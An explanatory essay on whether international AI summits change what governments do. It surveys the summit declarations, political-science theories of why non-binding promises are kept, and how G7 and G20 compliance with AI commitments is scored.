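# Do international AI summits change what states do?

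## What the AI summits are, and what it means for one to change state behaviour

At an international summit, heads of state or government meet in person to discuss a subject and usually issue a joint text at the end. Governments have held four summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. The texts from these summits set out shared aims for AI and in places promise action, but no court or international body can make a government carry them out.

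People close to the summits disagree about whether they matter. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo, argues that the first two meetings pushed governments and companies to act. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that after the third meeting, in Paris, some European officials said they were thinking of asking for no more summits because so little had come of it. Whether the summits matter depends on what governments would have done without them, which neither side works out.

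### The summits so far

A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, suggested in 2018 that London host a global AI summit by the end of 2019 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The British government held the first summit in 2023 at Bletchley Park, a codebreaking site in the Second World War. Each later host has changed the event's name and much of its agenda.

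| Place and name | Date | Main document | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU |
| | | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
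| New Delhi, AI Impact Summit | 19 February 2026 (date in the declaration) | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Geneva, Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | None yet | None yet |

These numbers come from lists published by the UK government in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian government in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) for Paris, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) for New Delhi. The Geneva dates come from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), by Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

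Sources give other totals, partly because governments can add their names late. The New Delhi text had 88 endorsers on 21 February 2026 and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, as the news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 entries. New Zealand was not represented at Bletchley Park but joined that declaration almost a year later. Joining evidently takes little effort, so a long list of names is weak evidence that a summit changed what states do.

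The states that did not sign a summit text can be more informative than those that did. China signed at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi but signed neither of the Seoul texts. The United States and the United Kingdom signed every text except the Paris statement.

Two older forums also make promises on AI, and much of the research on summit promises concerns them. The G7 is a yearly meeting of the leaders of seven large industrial democracies and the EU. They adopted a joint vision for AI at Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018. The G20 brings together nineteen large economies, the EU and, since 2023, the African Union. Its leaders endorsed AI principles at Osaka in 2019.

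### Who prepares a summit

The government hosting an AI summit picks the theme, drafts the agenda and decides whom to invite. Each leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, who prepares for the summit and negotiates with the other sherpas. The sherpas usually settle much of the text before the leaders arrive. Ministers may also hold their own session and issue a separate text, as they did on the second day in Seoul.

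Summits differ in size and in how much organisation the host sets up around them. Britain capped attendance at Bletchley Park at 100 people, by CSIS's account, while France received more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made agreement harder to reach. France also took India as co-chair and set up a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions. More than 800 people joined working groups that met from the summer of 2024, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). For Geneva, the Swiss government has put its department for environment, transport, energy and communications in charge and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction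 for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The AI summits have no permanent office. The G7 rotates hosting among its members in a fixed order, and the G20 alternates between regions. Velasco and colleagues described the choice of AI summit hosts as ad hoc, and proposed a small standing team that would carry over from one summit to the next. They note that a secretariat could track commitments between meetings. Without one, the government hosting the next summit decides whether to check on last year's promises. The organisers in Seoul did plan something similar. The UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), provided for "a limited number of participants" to tell the other leaders how they were fulfilling their Bletchley Park promises.

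### Why a declaration is not law

The text that comes out of a summit is usually a declaration; the G7 and G20 often call theirs a communiqué. The Department of Justice Canada contrasts it with a treaty, which is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whatever its title. A declaration generally sets out principles. It may carry political or moral force, but states do not sign and ratify it as they would a treaty. (Journalists and officials speak of "signatories" all the same, and the word is too handy to give up. It means a government that let its name stand under the text.)

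The United Nations Treaty Collection cautions that a document's title can hint at what the parties intended but does not settle its legal status, so one has to read the wording. The wording of the AI texts leaves little doubt that they are not legally binding, since none of the four summits produced a clause on ratification, settling disputes or penalties. At New Delhi the signatories also described several of the initiatives they mentioned as "voluntary and non-binding". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the whole declaration as nonbinding.

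A government that ignores a declaration risks only complaints, embarrassment at the next meeting and perhaps criticism at home. Still, governments do not treat the words as worthless. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, and a spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States also refused, reportedly because it disliked the language on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. If the text had no consequences, neither government would have had much reason to accept a week of headlines about its refusal.

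### Saying, doing, and doing because of the summit

A summit can change what states say. States may later do what they said, either because of the summit or for unrelated reasons. People arguing about summits often conclude from a change in what states say that the summit changed what they do, so it helps to define some terms.

A commitment, or promise, is a public, collective statement that the participants will take a specific future action. This is close to the definition used by research groups at the University of Toronto, which have scored compliance with G7 promises every year since 1996. The rulebook for that scoring, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), requires a commitment to be discrete, precise, politically binding, future-oriented and collectively agreed. "We pledge" qualifies, but "we welcome" and general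 hopes for peace or prosperity do not. Much of any AI summit declaration fails this test. For instance, the New Delhi signatories "take note of" a voluntary charter on access to AI, which does not commit them to do anything.

Compliance is the extent to which a state later does what it committed to do, whatever its reason. A government that passed the relevant law before the summit complies as fully as one that changed its policy afterwards.

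A commitment's depth is how far a state must depart from what it would have done anyway to keep it. The Toronto definition includes promises with no depth, because a promise to continue past behaviour counts. Including them is defensible, since a government that promises to carry on gives up some freedom to stop, but they are easy to keep. The Seoul texts contain both shallow and deeper commitments. The leaders wrote that they "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced AI models. A country that already had one needed to do very little to meet this commitment. Their ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which the risks from an advanced AI model would become severe, with the ambition of having proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was new work with a target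 date, though the ministers described it only as a plan and an ambition.

The summit effect is the difference between what a state did and what it would have done without the summit. For a single promise one can write it as a difference between two probabilities:

summit effect = P(act given the promise) − P(act without it)

Compliance measures only the share of promised actions that governments carry out. A summit's effect is that share minus the share they would have carried out without the promises, so a summit with higher compliance can have a smaller effect. As an invented example, suppose governments at one summit make ten easy promises and keep eight, but would have taken the same eight actions anyway because ministries had already budgeted for them. Compliance is 80%, and the effect is zero. At another summit, governments make ten hard promises and keep five, but would have taken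 only one of the ten actions without the promises. Compliance is 50%, and the effect is 50% minus 10%, or 40 percentage points.

A compliance score sets only wide limits on the effect. With 80% compliance, the effect could be as high as 80 percentage points, if none of the ten actions would otherwise have happened, or as low as minus 20, if all ten would have. It could be negative because a government might treat its signature as a substitute for the policy.

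The Toronto manual argues that promises should be taken seriously because leaders and their representatives spend enormous amounts of time negotiating them, which would make little sense if they didn't intend to comply. That may well be right about compliance, but it doesn't show that the promises change what states do. Officials will also haggle for days to make sure a promise covers only what their government already plans to do.

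Nobody can observe what a state would have done had it made the opposite choice about a summit promise, so researchers need a stand-in. The obvious one is states that did not sign, but this comparison can be badly misleading. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, yet they were among the first countries to set up AI safety institutes. A naive comparison would suggest that refusing to sign a summit text makes a government test more AI models. In other cases, the governments that sign already intended to act, so the comparison overstates the summit's effect.

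Timing is no more reliable as evidence of a summit's effect. Velasco and colleagues list the founding of those institutes among the early achievements of the summit series, and it may have been one. But governments like to have something to announce at a summit. Officials may have finished a plan announced there months before, or they may have hurried to have it ready, in which case the summit brought it forward by, say, six months.

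The formula is also narrower than the question because it covers only promises. A summit may change what a government does without any promise, for example when hosting one forces a ministry to decide what it thinks about AI. A compliance score would not measure that kind of effect.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this question. Theory can explain why a government might keep a promise that nobody enforces, which suggests where to look for an effect. The Toronto scores measure how far G7 and G20 members kept their promises, and statistical studies built on them can show which features of a promise, such as a deadline, go with better compliance. Estimating what states would have done without a promise requires a study that compares behaviour under a promise with similar behaviour without one. The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, where individual states announced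 their own pledges, provide a record of what governments completed when others expected them to report back. Peer review, in which officials from other states examine one state's performance, provides a longer record of the same kind. On AI itself, the successive declarations show what governments were willing to say. What governments and companies did afterwards shows whether they kept their word, but it can reveal an effect only where independent evidence, such as an earlier plan or budget, indicates what they would have done anyway.

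## Why a promise that nobody can enforce might still be kept

Political scientists have argued for decades about why governments keep their international promises. Most of them had treaties in mind, so their theories need some adjusting to fit summit declarations. They disagree less about whether governments comply. In a review of the field, the political scientist Beth Simmons noted that even some leading realists, who think that power and interest drive what states do, would admit that compliance with international law is fairly widespread. Whether a summit can have an effect depends on why governments comply.

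### Promising only what one already intends

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains the sceptical view with a story about school orchestras. A school board member doubts that cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras don't like to embarrass themselves, so those in her district may have switched to easier music.

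Governments choose which agreements to sign, and they seldom put great effort into negotiating one that they expect to break. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that they chose agreements that were easy to keep. To interpret the rate, one has to know each agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it.

Deep agreements, they argue, need punishment. Their example has two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no treaty. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains even more, for one round, by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. Suppose a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation for T rounds. One can write the condition for the treaty to hold as

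gain from cheating once ≤ benefit of cooperation per round × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where δ is the value of a benefit next round compared with the same benefit now. With δ at 0.95, as in their example, a punishment of two rounds protects a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than they raise the benefit of cooperating, so they need longer punishments. But the sum in brackets can never exceed 19, even if cooperation ends for good. Beyond a cut of about 37%, cheating pays even under permanent punishment.

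The history that Downs and colleagues review mostly fits their argument. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at about the existing level. Its successor would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. In trade, where promises did become more demanding, governments also made it easier to retaliate against violators.

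The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War are awkward cases, though, because they were deep but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but they question how deep these were, because the Soviet system that serves as the baseline was about to disappear. That is a fair point, but it exposes a weakness in their theory. Depth depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and a sceptic can nearly always find a reason to judge an agreement shallower.

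Applied to AI summits, the theory implies that governments will keep promises that match their existing plans and budgets. Promises that would require a government to give up an advantage over a rival will fail, or more likely never get into the text. Downs and colleagues also suggest that deep agreements may have to be limited to a few members, although they say they don't know whether states have to choose between depth and a large membership. If they do, the Seoul leaders' text, with ten countries, had a better chance of including a difficult commitment than the New Delhi text, with 90.

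### Promising more than one intends

Leaders at economic summits seem less careful than this theory implies. *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?*, a 1992 article by the economists von Furstenberg and Daniels, scored the G7's economic promises from 1975 to 1989 and found that follow-through was low. The economists concluded that leaders took real risks with their reputations, and often lost, rather than mainly exchanging safe promises.

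In this account, overpromising can be rational. A bold promise wins a leader applause at home now, and if it fails, the leader loses credibility later. A politician who expects to face only one more election has little reason to worry about that later loss, and looking helpless in front of voters may do more damage than missing a target. So leaders make their promises bolder until the extra applause no longer outweighs the expected loss. Voters learn to discount bold promises, but no leader gains by being the first to stop exaggerating.

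The two theories disagree about how serious the consequences of breaking a promise are. Governments that face serious consequences will promise little and keep their word, while those that face minor ones will promise a lot and deliver part of it. Breaking a declaration that no parliament ratifies probably has minor consequences, which favours von Furstenberg and Daniels. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for judging whether summits matter, because either theory could be true even if summits had no effect. Compliance scores would then be near 90% under the first theory and near 30% under the second.

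Von Furstenberg and Daniels think that agreed procedures for checking results could raise compliance and discourage false promises, because failure does more damage when the score is public. If they are right, a summit series that began to track its promises would issue more modest declarations. Someone who read only the declarations might mistake that for a loss of ambition.

### Breaking a promise without meaning to

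In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) openly assume that states tend to keep their agreements. Lawyers often say that almost all nations obey almost all international law almost all of the time, but Chayes and Chayes knew of nobody who had supplied evidence for this. They think the opposite claim, that states comply only when it suits them, is just as impossible to prove.

Governments might keep a promise that nobody can enforce for several reasons. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule rather than reconsider each year whether it is still worthwhile. Anyone in a ministry who wants to break the rule has to persuade colleagues. Negotiating also makes a government work out what it wants. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the State Department drafted the American position, and nine other bodies, including the space agency and the budget office, had to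 approve it. A position that has passed such a review probably reflects lasting interests. Finally, officials feel obliged to obey the law.

If states generally mean to comply, most failures to comply must have some cause other than cheating. Chayes and Chayes name vague wording, lack of capacity and the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it covers. Most of the rest were developing countries, which couldn't report fully without technical help, so threatening them would have achieved nothing. Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer procedures for settling what a text means, technical and financial assistance, and reporting that forces a government to explain itself in front of the others. Downs and colleagues named this approach the managerial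 school.

Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but they had no good way to monitor captains, and compliance was poor. In 1978 they began requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all shipowners complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that the authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Easy inspection and the threat of detention arrived together, so the case can't show which one led shipowners to comply. It does suggest that negotiators should prefer promises about things an outsider can check.

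The managerial theory is weaker for summits than for treaties, because a declaration gives officials no legal rule to follow. Chayes and Chayes do discuss one non-binding text, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which included promises on human rights in Eastern Europe. They argue that it and the human rights treaties set off a slow process and helped bring about the revolutions of the 1980s. This may be right, but they offer it as an interpretation and do not test it.

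The theory is still useful for AI because it predicts that failures should cluster around vague promises and among governments with few technical staff, and should become rarer where someone clarifies the text or lends experts. The ministers at Seoul, for example, planned to work out when the risks from a model become severe. If a government contributed nothing, Chayes and Chayes would first ask whether it employed anyone who could do the work, whereas Downs and colleagues would ask whether it had ever wanted an answer.

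### Winning an argument at home

All of this treats a government as a single decision-maker. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international bargaining as a game that each leader plays at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with the leader's own ministers, legislators, party figures and interest groups. A deal works only if enough of the people at the domestic table accept it. Putnam calls the set of deals that would pass at home the "win-set".

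His main case is the G7 summit at Bonn in 1978. The world economy was growing slowly, and the United States wanted West Germany and Japan to spend more, while they complained that Americans burned too much imported oil. According to Time's *West Germans fear inflation more than U.S. displeasure*, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had assured West Germany's partners at the 1977 London summit that its economy would grow by 5% that year, but it grew by only 2.4%. At Bonn, Schmidt promised extra fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7% growth in Japan.

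Putnam found that each promise had supporters at home who had been losing the argument. Officials in Schmidt's office wanted a stimulus, but the finance ministry, the smaller coalition party and the central bank opposed it. Putnam writes that Schmidt acted reluctant in public and "let himself be pushed". In Tokyo, the trade ministry used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. American negotiators even invited foreign governments to press them harder on oil imports.

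The governments then carried out nearly the whole package. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter decided what to do about oil prices. Both sides of the debate in Washington still agreed that his oil promise mattered, although the other governments' early action should have tempted him to drop it. In April 1979 Carter chose a gradual plan that raised prices to world levels by October 1981, about nine months after the promised date.

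Putnam thinks the governments very probably would not have done it without the summit, at least not on that scale or by then, though he admits that such a claim is hard to establish. The best evidence comes from insiders' estimates. An insider at Japan's finance ministry, which had been on the losing side, attributed the decision 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics. A trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty. Both are rough guesses by interested parties, but they concern the effect of the summit itself.

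Putnam argues that a summit can help a faction at home in two ways. It can offer a deal that no domestic bargain could supply, such as one that brings more export jobs because other countries' economies are growing. Foreign opinion can also persuade undecided people or encourage a minority. Putnam calls this second effect reverberation, and warns that pressure from a country the public sees as an adversary is more likely to cause a backlash.

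The theory also predicts when a summit will have no effect. According to a 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, international institutions matter when the supporters of compliance are strong enough to win with outside help, but not so strong that they would have won without it. As an invented example, suppose a policy needs more than half the votes in a cabinet, and a summit moves 10% of the votes in its favor. A faction that starts with 45% wins because of the summit, one with 30% still loses, and one with 55% would have won anyway. The summit changes only the first government's policy, though the third government complies just as fully.

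Nobody knows how common the middle case is. Bonn is famous partly because it went so well, and one success can show that the mechanism exists but not how often it operates. To test the theory on AI summits, one would look at governments that were already split, for example between a technology ministry that wanted a testing body and a treasury that did not want to pay for it. The evidence would be officials quoting the summit text in that dispute.

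### Vague texts, and work done by others

Governments often have good reasons to keep a text soft, meaning non-binding, imprecise or both. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that soft law serves states' interests, and Cormier, Heinzel and Reinsberg (2024), in *Informally Governing International Development*, summarise the point as reducing obligation through deliberate imprecision. Vagueness may be all that the participants can agree on at that stage, or a sensible choice when they can't foresee how the rule will apply, although a sceptic can read it as an admission that the words are empty.

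Chayes and Chayes give an example of general commitments that became specific. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research and policy, as far as each state's means allowed. Two years later, with firmer scientific evidence, the Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out. Downs and colleagues' reply that most of the cuts came before ratification applies here too, but it leaves open whether the early talks encouraged those cuts. If soft law works this way for AI, each declaration should turn some of the last one's general aims into specific duties. If hosts only restate the aims or replace them, states probably kept the declarations vague to avoid obligation.

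A summit may also work through organisations that never signed anything. The G7 has no staff or budget of its own, so it can't run programmes, but its leaders can name a priority and count on others to act on it. Political scientists call it orchestration when a body steers others by encouraging and supporting their voluntary cooperation. Cormier and colleagues, who test the idea on aid spending, give the example of the 2009 summit at L'Aquila, where leaders backed a new partnership on food security. G7 countries set up a trust fund for it, other donors paid in, and the World Bank has run the fund since.

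The AI summits also lack staff and money, so orchestration would suit them. Its results would show up in the work programmes of standards bodies, research funders and international organisations rather than in national law. It is hard to tell who influenced whom, because partner organisations help to prepare the G7's texts. One of them may get its existing plans written into a declaration and then appear to follow the leaders' call.

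### How well the theories fit AI

Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. Having so few countries involved should help promises hold, because each can watch the others and respond directly to a breach. But summit hosts invite dozens of governments, most of which have no frontier developer to restrain. Chayes and Chayes think agreements can survive a good deal of noncompliance until a major player breaks the central bargain. If states agreed to limit frontier development, full compliance by 80 other signatories would not make up for a breach by the United States or China.

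Rivalry between the United States and China strengthens the sceptical theory. A promise to slow AI development resembles the deep tariff cut, since whoever cheats may gain a lead. Rivalry also weakens Putnam's mechanism where it would matter most. An American official who wants stricter rules won't persuade many people by pointing out that China wants them too. Pressure from allies is less likely to backfire, so summits have a better chance of tipping domestic arguments in countries such as Canada or Japan.

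Some promises don't put states in competition with each other. A government that tests AI models for dangerous abilities learns something useful whether or not other governments do the same, so it can keep a promise to test without any threat of punishment. For the same reason, it might have started testing without making the promise.

Fast technical change weakens the repeated-game argument, because the threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating only if governments value the future enough. If a government believes that a lead gained this year could be decisive, its δ might fall from 0.95 to, say, 0.5. Even permanent punishment then counts for no more than the loss of one round's benefit, and in the tariff example one round of punishment was too little to protect a 5% cut. Fast change also strengthens the case for general wording, because a detailed technical threshold may be out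 of date before the next summit. But with general wording, nobody can say clearly whether a government complied.

States also have trouble seeing what others do. Xinyuan Dai, who studies how international agreements gather information, points out that the dominant theory credits institutions with telling states who has complied, but that scholars have made little effort to explain how. The nuclear non-proliferation system sends inspectors, but the AI summits have no equivalent, and outsiders can't easily check how a company trained or tested a model. Chayes and Chayes describe a similar problem in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration checked its missile defence tests against secret rules and declared that the tests complied with a treaty. They doubt that Washington would have accepted such assurances from Moscow.

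Under these conditions, a summit effect is most plausible for domestic steps that outsiders can see and that give no advantage to a rival, such as funding a testing institute. It is least plausible for limits on what the leading developers may build. The table lists the evidence that would count for and against each mechanism.

| Theory | If summits work | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow promises (Downs and colleagues) | States depart from earlier plans, and others punish those that break deep promises | Compliance is high, but mostly with things already in budgets |
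| Rational overpromising (von Furstenberg and Daniels) | Public checking makes promises more modest and delivery better | Leaders promise boldly, deliver little and pay no price |
| Managerial school (Chayes and Chayes) | Compliance rises after clearer wording, reporting or technical help | States with clear texts and enough staff still fail |
| Two-level games (Putnam) | A losing faction cites the promise and wins | The side that was already ahead at home wins, or foreign pressure backfires |
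| Soft law (Abbott and Snidal) | Later texts turn general aims into specific duties | Later texts repeat or drop the aims |
| Orchestration (Cormier and colleagues) | Other organisations move money and staff towards the summit's priorities | They continue with plans that predate the summit |

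## How G7 and G20 promises are scored, and how the promises on AI have scored

Two research teams have used different methods to score how well G7 governments keep their summit promises. One found that leaders delivered about a third of what they promised, while the other puts average compliance at 78%. The lower figure roughly fits the theory that leaders promise more than they intend to do, and the higher one is closer to what one would expect if they promise only what they already intend. Because the methods differ, the gap between the figures is little help in deciding which theory is right.

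### Change achieved, divided by change promised

Von Furstenberg and Daniels, the economists who scored the G7's promises of 1975 to 1989, needed a number that would work for inflation, trade and budget deficits alike. They divided the change that a country achieved by the change that its leader had promised:

score = change achieved ÷ change promised

Suppose an economy is growing by 3% a year and its leader promises 5% for next year. The promised change is 2 percentage points. If growth reaches 4%, the country has achieved half of that and scores 0.5. If growth stays at 3%, it scores 0. If growth falls to 2%, the country has moved one point in the wrong direction and scores −0.5. The economists capped the scores at 1 and −1, so a country that overshoots to 6% still scores 1. They also made no allowance for outside events such as a recession abroad, because leaders presumably knew about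 such risks when they made the promise.

The economists found 209 promises that were specific enough to score. The average was 0.317, or in their words "30 percent proof". To rule out luck, they worked out how far this average would typically stray from zero if the promises had no bearing on what happened. They assumed that the scores would then have a standard deviation of 1, which gives the average a standard error of

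1 ÷ √(209 − 1) ≈ 0.069

They required the average to exceed twice its standard error, or about 0.14. The average was 0.317, well above that threshold, so across all the promises, outcomes at least tended to move in the promised direction. No single country's average exceeds twice its own standard error, although Canada's, at 0.391, comes very close.

The scores varied a lot by subject. Twenty-five promises on energy averaged 0.668, while 84 on inflation, the largest group, averaged 0.222. They varied even more between summits, from 0.86 for Venice in 1987 to −0.45 for Toronto a year later. The ten promises about measures that governments control directly, mostly fiscal ones, averaged 0.278, no better than the rest. That is surprising if effort raised the scores, because a government can surely pass a budget more reliably than it can lower inflation. With so few promises, though, the result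 may be due to chance.

A government can score high on this measure without any effort. If forecasters already expect growth to rise from 3% to 5%, a leader who promises 5% can score 1 by doing nothing. This is because the formula compares next year with this year, when measuring a summit's effect would require comparing next year with what it would have been without the summit. Von Furstenberg and Daniels wrote that they "dare not say" whether good forecasting or effort explained their result. A government can also score 0 after working hard to keep its promise, if it holds growth at 3% in a year when growth would otherwise have collapsed.

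### From summit text to percentage

The research groups at the University of Toronto built on this method, but they grade what governments do rather than what happens to the economy. They follow a manual by the Global Governance Program, which they last revised in May 2026.

The researchers begin by splitting the summit's texts into individual commitments. A sentence containing "and" often counts as two. For example, a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and alternative sources is two commitments, because a government could do either without the other. The researchers counted 148 commitments from the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. That was too many to follow up, so they selected 20 "priority" commitments.

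For each priority commitment, they define the terms and write a rule that sets out which actions earn which mark. Analysts then search official documents and news reports for what each member did between that summit and the next. They give each member one of three marks:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment

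If analysts have searched everywhere they can and found no evidence, the member gets −1. The researchers average the marks across members, and for the public they often turn the result into a percentage:

percentage = (average mark + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A commitment on which every member gets 0 therefore scores 50%. The manual still contains a note about a scale from −100% to +100%, on which an average of +0.5 would be 50% instead of 75%, so it is worth checking which scale an older report uses.

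### Why a third and 78% do not compare

Von Furstenberg and Daniels give a government that does nothing a score of 0, while the Toronto analysts give it −1. The table compares the two scales. Scores for partial delivery correspond only approximately, because the Toronto analysts score each commitment by its own rule.

| What happens | Von Furstenberg and Daniels | Toronto mark | Toronto percentage |
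|---|---|---|---|
| Everything promised | 1 | +1 | 100% |
| About half of it | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Nothing | 0 | −1 | 0% |
| The full opposite | −1 | −1 | 0% |

Suppose a government makes four promises, keeps two in full, ignores one and does the opposite of the last. Von Furstenberg and Daniels would score these 1, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.25. The Toronto analysts would score them +1, +1, −1 and −1, for an average of 0, which they would report as 50%. The Toronto figure is twice as high because the analysts give a reversal the same score as inaction.

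The Toronto formula converts 0.317 to 66%, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the formula would give 50% to a government under which nothing changed.

The teams also graded different things. If a government passes the stimulus its leader promised and growth falls anyway, the Toronto analysts could give it +1 for the stimulus, while von Furstenberg and Daniels would give it a negative score for the growth. The two economists also graded only economic promises, while the Toronto groups cover subjects as varied as wildfires and border control. The two averages therefore don't show that the G7 became more than twice as reliable.

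### Two promises from Kananaskis

In the AI statement from Kananaskis, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the leaders committed to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms. This included helping the firms get access to computing power. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave +1 to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU, and 0 to Japan and the United States. The sum is short:

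(6 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 8 = 0.75

(0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 87.5, reported as 88%

The governments compiled their own list of what they were doing about this promise, and the Government of Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* presents it as "existing and planned" investments and initiatives. Canada listed $174 million over three years for programmes to encourage AI adoption. Japan's entry includes an AI law that its parliament passed in May 2025, the month before the summit. Existing programmes are good evidence that a government kept a promise to sustain its investments, but they can't show that the promise produced those investments. One could argue, however, that the promise made them harder to cut.

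The lowest score in the same assessment went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals that meet agreed standards. France, Germany and Japan got −1 and every other member got 0, which averages −0.38, or 31%. The G7 did publish its *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) on 31 October, about four and a half months after the summit, though someone who saw only the score would probably guess otherwise.

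Other parts of the promise may explain the score. Leaders had also promised to set minimum criteria, to work with industry, Indigenous Peoples and others, and to evaluate the effects on markets. The analysts may also have wanted each member to act individually. But a 2023 promise to have ministers set up a process for discussing generative AI scored 100%, and its main product was also a set of joint documents within months. A score can evidently depend as much on how the analysts write and apply the rule as on what governments do.

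Kananaskis scored 80% across all 20 commitments, lower than the 90% for the summits of 2021 and 2022, 96% for 2023 and 92% for 2024. The EU led with 95%, followed by Canada, the host, with 93% and the United Kingdom with 90%. France and the United States had 73% and Japan 65%. An interim assessment up to late December had put the average at 75%, and about five more months of evidence raised it by five points.

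The Toronto manual reports an average G20 score of 72% on 11 promises from an emergency summit on COVID-19 in March 2020. Germany scored 95% and Mexico 50%. The researchers checked after only two months, so it would be unfair to compare this figure with the G7's full-year scores.

### The record on AI

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) put average compliance with the G7's AI commitments at 92%, compared with 78% for commitments on all subjects since the summits began. Kirton, the political scientist who directs the Toronto groups, inferred that governments do what their leaders promised together. The 92% average covers four commitments, one each from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The table adds the later G7 scores and one from the G20.

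| Summit | What leaders promised on AI | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs, including for women and underrepresented groups | 75% |
| G7 Biarritz, 2019 | Continue to explore ways to advance and share work on AI | 100% |
| G7 Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open, human-centred approach | 94% |
| G7 Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up a process for discussing generative AI | 100% |
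| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussions on governing AI | 100% |
| G7 Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by smaller firms | 88% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

The seven G7 scores average 91%, so the extra years barely change Kirton's result. But the AI scores should be compared with the average for the same summit, not with 78%, which covers five decades of summits and is well below what the G7 has scored lately on almost everything. AI beat the same-summit average by four points in 2021, four in 2023, two in 2024 and eight in 2025. With eight members and three possible marks, changing one member's mark from 0 to +1 raises a commitment's score by about six points, so AI's advantage in each of those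 years is roughly the effect of one analyst's decision about one country.

AI looks even less exceptional as part of a larger group of promises. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counts 332 G7 commitments on these subjects and quantum technology. Researchers had scored 22 of them, and Scott puts the average at 74%, slightly below the figure for all subjects. That average is hard to reconcile with Scott's yearly scores, which were 72% in the worst year and 94%, 97% and 100% in others, so one of these figures may be wrong.

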